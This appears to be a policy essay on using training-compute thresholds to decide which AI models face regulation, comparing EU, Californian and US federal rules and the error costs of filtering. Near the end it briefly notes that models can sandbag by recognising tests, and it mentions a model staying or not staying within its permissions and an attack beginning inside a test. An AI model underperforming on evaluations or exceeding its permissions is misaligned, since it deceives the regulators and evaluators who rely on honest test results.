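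The filter's weakness is that nobody examines the systems it misses, so even a perfect battery can find only the dangerous systems that the marker passes on. Suppose a new training method lets half of the dangerous systems escape the marker. The battery then finds 4 or 5 of the 10, and testing every system becomes cheaper than filtering. The regulator wouldn't see the problem in its records, because the drop in dangerous systems found would look like an improvement.

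### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute should serve as an easily measured marker. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there are no test results or user counts yet. It is simple to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold spares small companies.

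A single marker can also provide legal certainty. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a developer can easily determine whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, which makes a rule based on that threshold easier to obey and enforce. A vague definition leads some companies to do more than the law requires and others to break it by accident.

Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and accept that some large models are harmless and some small ones are not. In their view, crossing the compute threshold should trigger government notification and testing of the model, and the test results should determine which safeguards it needs. They would allow precautions based on compute alone if the developer could drop them once they proved unnecessary. Risk estimates and capability tests are better proxies, but they come too late or cost too much to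 serve as the first filter.

The alternative to a filter is to test everything. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this would require thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no risk, which only the largest companies could afford. In the example above, testing everything finds 0.45 more dangerous systems on average and takes 392 more test batteries.

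### Hooker's criticism

Sara Hooker made the opposing case in a 2024 essay, when she led the research arm of the language-model company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument. Thresholds work well for low birth weight, or for the distance between aircraft and obstacles, because those measures have a direct, well-documented link to harm. Compute has a weaker link to harm, because better data, later training and new designs raise capability without more compute, and the harm a model does also depends on its training data, its safeguards and how people use it.

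Hooker's examples include Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B despite having less than a twentieth as many parameters. As with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, we can't tell from parameter counts which model used more compute. The comparison also spans different generations, while a threshold is meant to pick out the strongest models at a given time. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, since a crude proxy may still be good enough to decide which models to test.

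That was a good answer in 2024, when the largest training runs still tended to produce the strongest models. It is weaker now because most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Misses have therefore increased, and a miss at the first stage can't be corrected later, whereas a false alarm only leads to one round of testing.

Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. Heavy reinforcement learning has undermined that advice. Heim later co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study proposes counting all computation that contributes directly to the final model's parameters, unless a specific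 exclusion applies. Erben, Negele and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, and say that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. But they still consider compute the best proxy available before a model's release.

### The European Union's design

The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models in this class have extra duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its training compute. The provider, which knows the model best, is therefore responsible for correcting a false alarm.

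Compute above the threshold is enough for the Act's presumption, but a model below the threshold also belongs to the class if suitable tests and benchmarks show that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers seven criteria in an annex to the Act, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Including the number of users lets the Commission account for a model that does harm mainly because many people rely on it.

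So the threshold doesn't limit what the whole procedure can catch, unlike the filter in the example with 500 systems. But designation catches a missed model only if somebody notices it. Developers have little reason to point it out, so how well designation works depends on how actively the Commission and the panel look for such models.

The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks as technology develops. Erben and colleagues, whose advice isn't the Commission's official position, suggest aiming the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of at a fixed level of capability. On this view, a model that crosses it is among the first that regulators should examine, but isn't necessarily dangerous. A fixed threshold wouldn't single out the most advanced models for long. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute used in training was growing about fourfold a year, and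 at that rate the biggest training run in two years would be 16 times as large as today's.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendments in force since 27 July 2026 don't suspend or delay the duties for providers of general-purpose models, though they give organisations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring.

### American definitions

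California's law sets a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's presumption but outside California's definition. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

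An earlier California bill, SB 1047, shows how joining a definition's tests with "or" or "and" changes which models it covers. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *or* likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so it would have included efficient models that used less compute. The final version, which the governor vetoed, dropped the performance test and covered models above 10²⁶ operations *and* above $100 million in training costs. It would therefore have had fewer false alarms than the May version but more misses.

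The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, sets thresholds for both compute and money. A frontier model is again one above 10²⁶ operations. Only "large" developers, which over three years have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A licensed outside organisation would assess "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

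An earlier draft used revenue alone. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this would have let a well-funded laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations. The basic reporting duties in the July bill have no revenue test, which closes most of that gap. But such a laboratory would still be exempt from the framework and audit requirements, because a "large" developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test.

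The bill also lets the regulator raise its thresholds but never lower them. Raising them is the right correction when many harmless models exceed them. When better methods let dangerous models stay below the thresholds, the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower them or add another test.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system, uses training cost and revenue as its thresholds rather than a count of operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year for an operator that offers them to others. The attack on Hugging Face prompted the bill, which its sponsors introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The bill probably wouldn't have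 covered that attack, which involved a model OpenAI hadn't released and began inside a test, because it applies only to systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

A single threshold can also be too high for a specialised danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A small virology model could fall below the first threshold but exceed the second.

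### What it costs to use more measures

The FRONTIER Act would use compute to identify which models need attention, and several measures to determine what happens next. A large developer would choose its own risk thresholds, but would have to explain in its framework how it sets them, tests each frontier model against them, uses outside assessors, and decides whether to release the model or use it internally.

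Companies already make decisions of this kind, and two have used their discretion in favour of caution. Anthropic counts the best score among several versions of a model, accepting more false alarms so that it has fewer misses. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, giving the model's faults more weight than its better performance.

The error-cost rule explains why outsiders may not want to rely on that discretion. A developer pays nearly the whole cost of a false alarm, in lost sales, but other people pay much of the cost of a miss. Suppose that a wrongly delayed release costs the developer $100 million, and that a dangerous release does $900 million of damage, of which the developer pays only $100 million. The developer's cutoff for holding the model back is then a 50% probability that it is dangerous, while society's cutoff is 10%. If a developer and a regulator both concluded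 from the same test results that the probability was 30%, the developer could decide to release the model and the regulator could decide to hold it back.

Government testing moves the decision to someone with different incentives, but it takes time. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill from November 2026 that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension. At the latest rate of progress METR has estimated, the longest time horizons grow by almost half in 60 days, so a developer could lose much of its lead while it waits.

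If the agency misses its deadline, the bill allows the developer to release the model. This protects companies from an endless review, but it also means an unfinished test counts as a pass. A staff shortage would lead to more missed deadlines, most likely for the strongest models, which take the longest to test. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, says outside testing organisations can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

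More recent proposals in Congress go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would all set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

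A decision based on several measures is also easier to dispute. Once the law has defined what to count, two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same count of operations. They could easily disagree about whether a model stays within its permissions, since tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute produced opposite results for GPT-6 Astra. A company that wants to avoid a restriction could cite the favourable test, and a court would have to decide which test measured the right thing. The certainty of a simple count matters more than the accuracy of several measures when the duty is easy to meet, such as notification. Accuracy matters more for a decision to block a release, and the developer should have a chance to challenge the evidence.

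### How a published threshold changes behaviour

Once a law sets a threshold, developers have a reason to stay just below it. If the threshold is on compute, a developer whose planned run is slightly over can cut it to just below and keep nearly all of the capability. If the exponent in the scaling law is 0.1, cutting a run from 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁶ widens the gap between the loss and its floor by only 2%. Heim and Koessler consider compute fairly resistant to this kind of avoidance, because a developer that uses less of it generally gets a less capable and therefore less risky model. Their reasoning holds only for large cuts, such as one from 10²⁷ operations to 10²⁶, which widens the gap by 26%.

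A developer can also stay under a compute threshold by moving work to where the law doesn't count it, for instance by having another model write the training text. The EU anticipated this in an introductory passage of the AI Act, which suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. Cohere warned in 2024 that thresholds might lead developers to game the count instead of reducing risk. It is hard to determine how often they do so. A cluster of models just below 10²⁶ operations would look suspicious, but developers also limit compute to save money.

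Updating the threshold helps if the regulator can do it quickly and in either direction. Agencies can usually change a regulation faster than a legislature can change a statute, so it makes sense for a law to state the threshold's purpose and let an agency set the number. Which way to move it is less obvious, because better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while evidence that models of a given size are safe and growth in the number of small companies that can afford a training run that large are reasons to raise it.

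A secondary trigger, such as the EU's power of designation, gives developers less reason to stay just below the compute threshold, because a capable model may be covered anyway. But it also removes some of the certainty that made compute attractive as a marker. For example, the May 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required developers to judge whether their model could "reasonably be expected" to match a larger one.

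Undisclosed tests are harder to prepare for, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess models' cyber capabilities and determine which are "covered frontier models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the NSA administers the benchmarks. But with a secret test, a developer can't predict whether its model will be covered, and it can hardly dispute a result if it isn't allowed to see the test. Secrecy doesn't prevent sandbagging either, because a model can recognise that it is being tested without having seen the questions. A reasonable compromise is to publish the property, the cutoff and the measured error rates, and keep only the tasks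 secret.

These safeguards don't show how many dangerous systems the filter misses. To find out, a regulator has to test some of the systems that the filter cleared, chosen at random so that developers can't predict which. In the example where the marker misses half of the dangerous systems, 5 of the 397 unflagged systems are dangerous. Running the battery on 100 of the unflagged systems would find at least one dangerous system about 72% of the time. It would also produce about five false alarms, so the regulator would have to examine each positive result more closely before concluding that the filter had failed.
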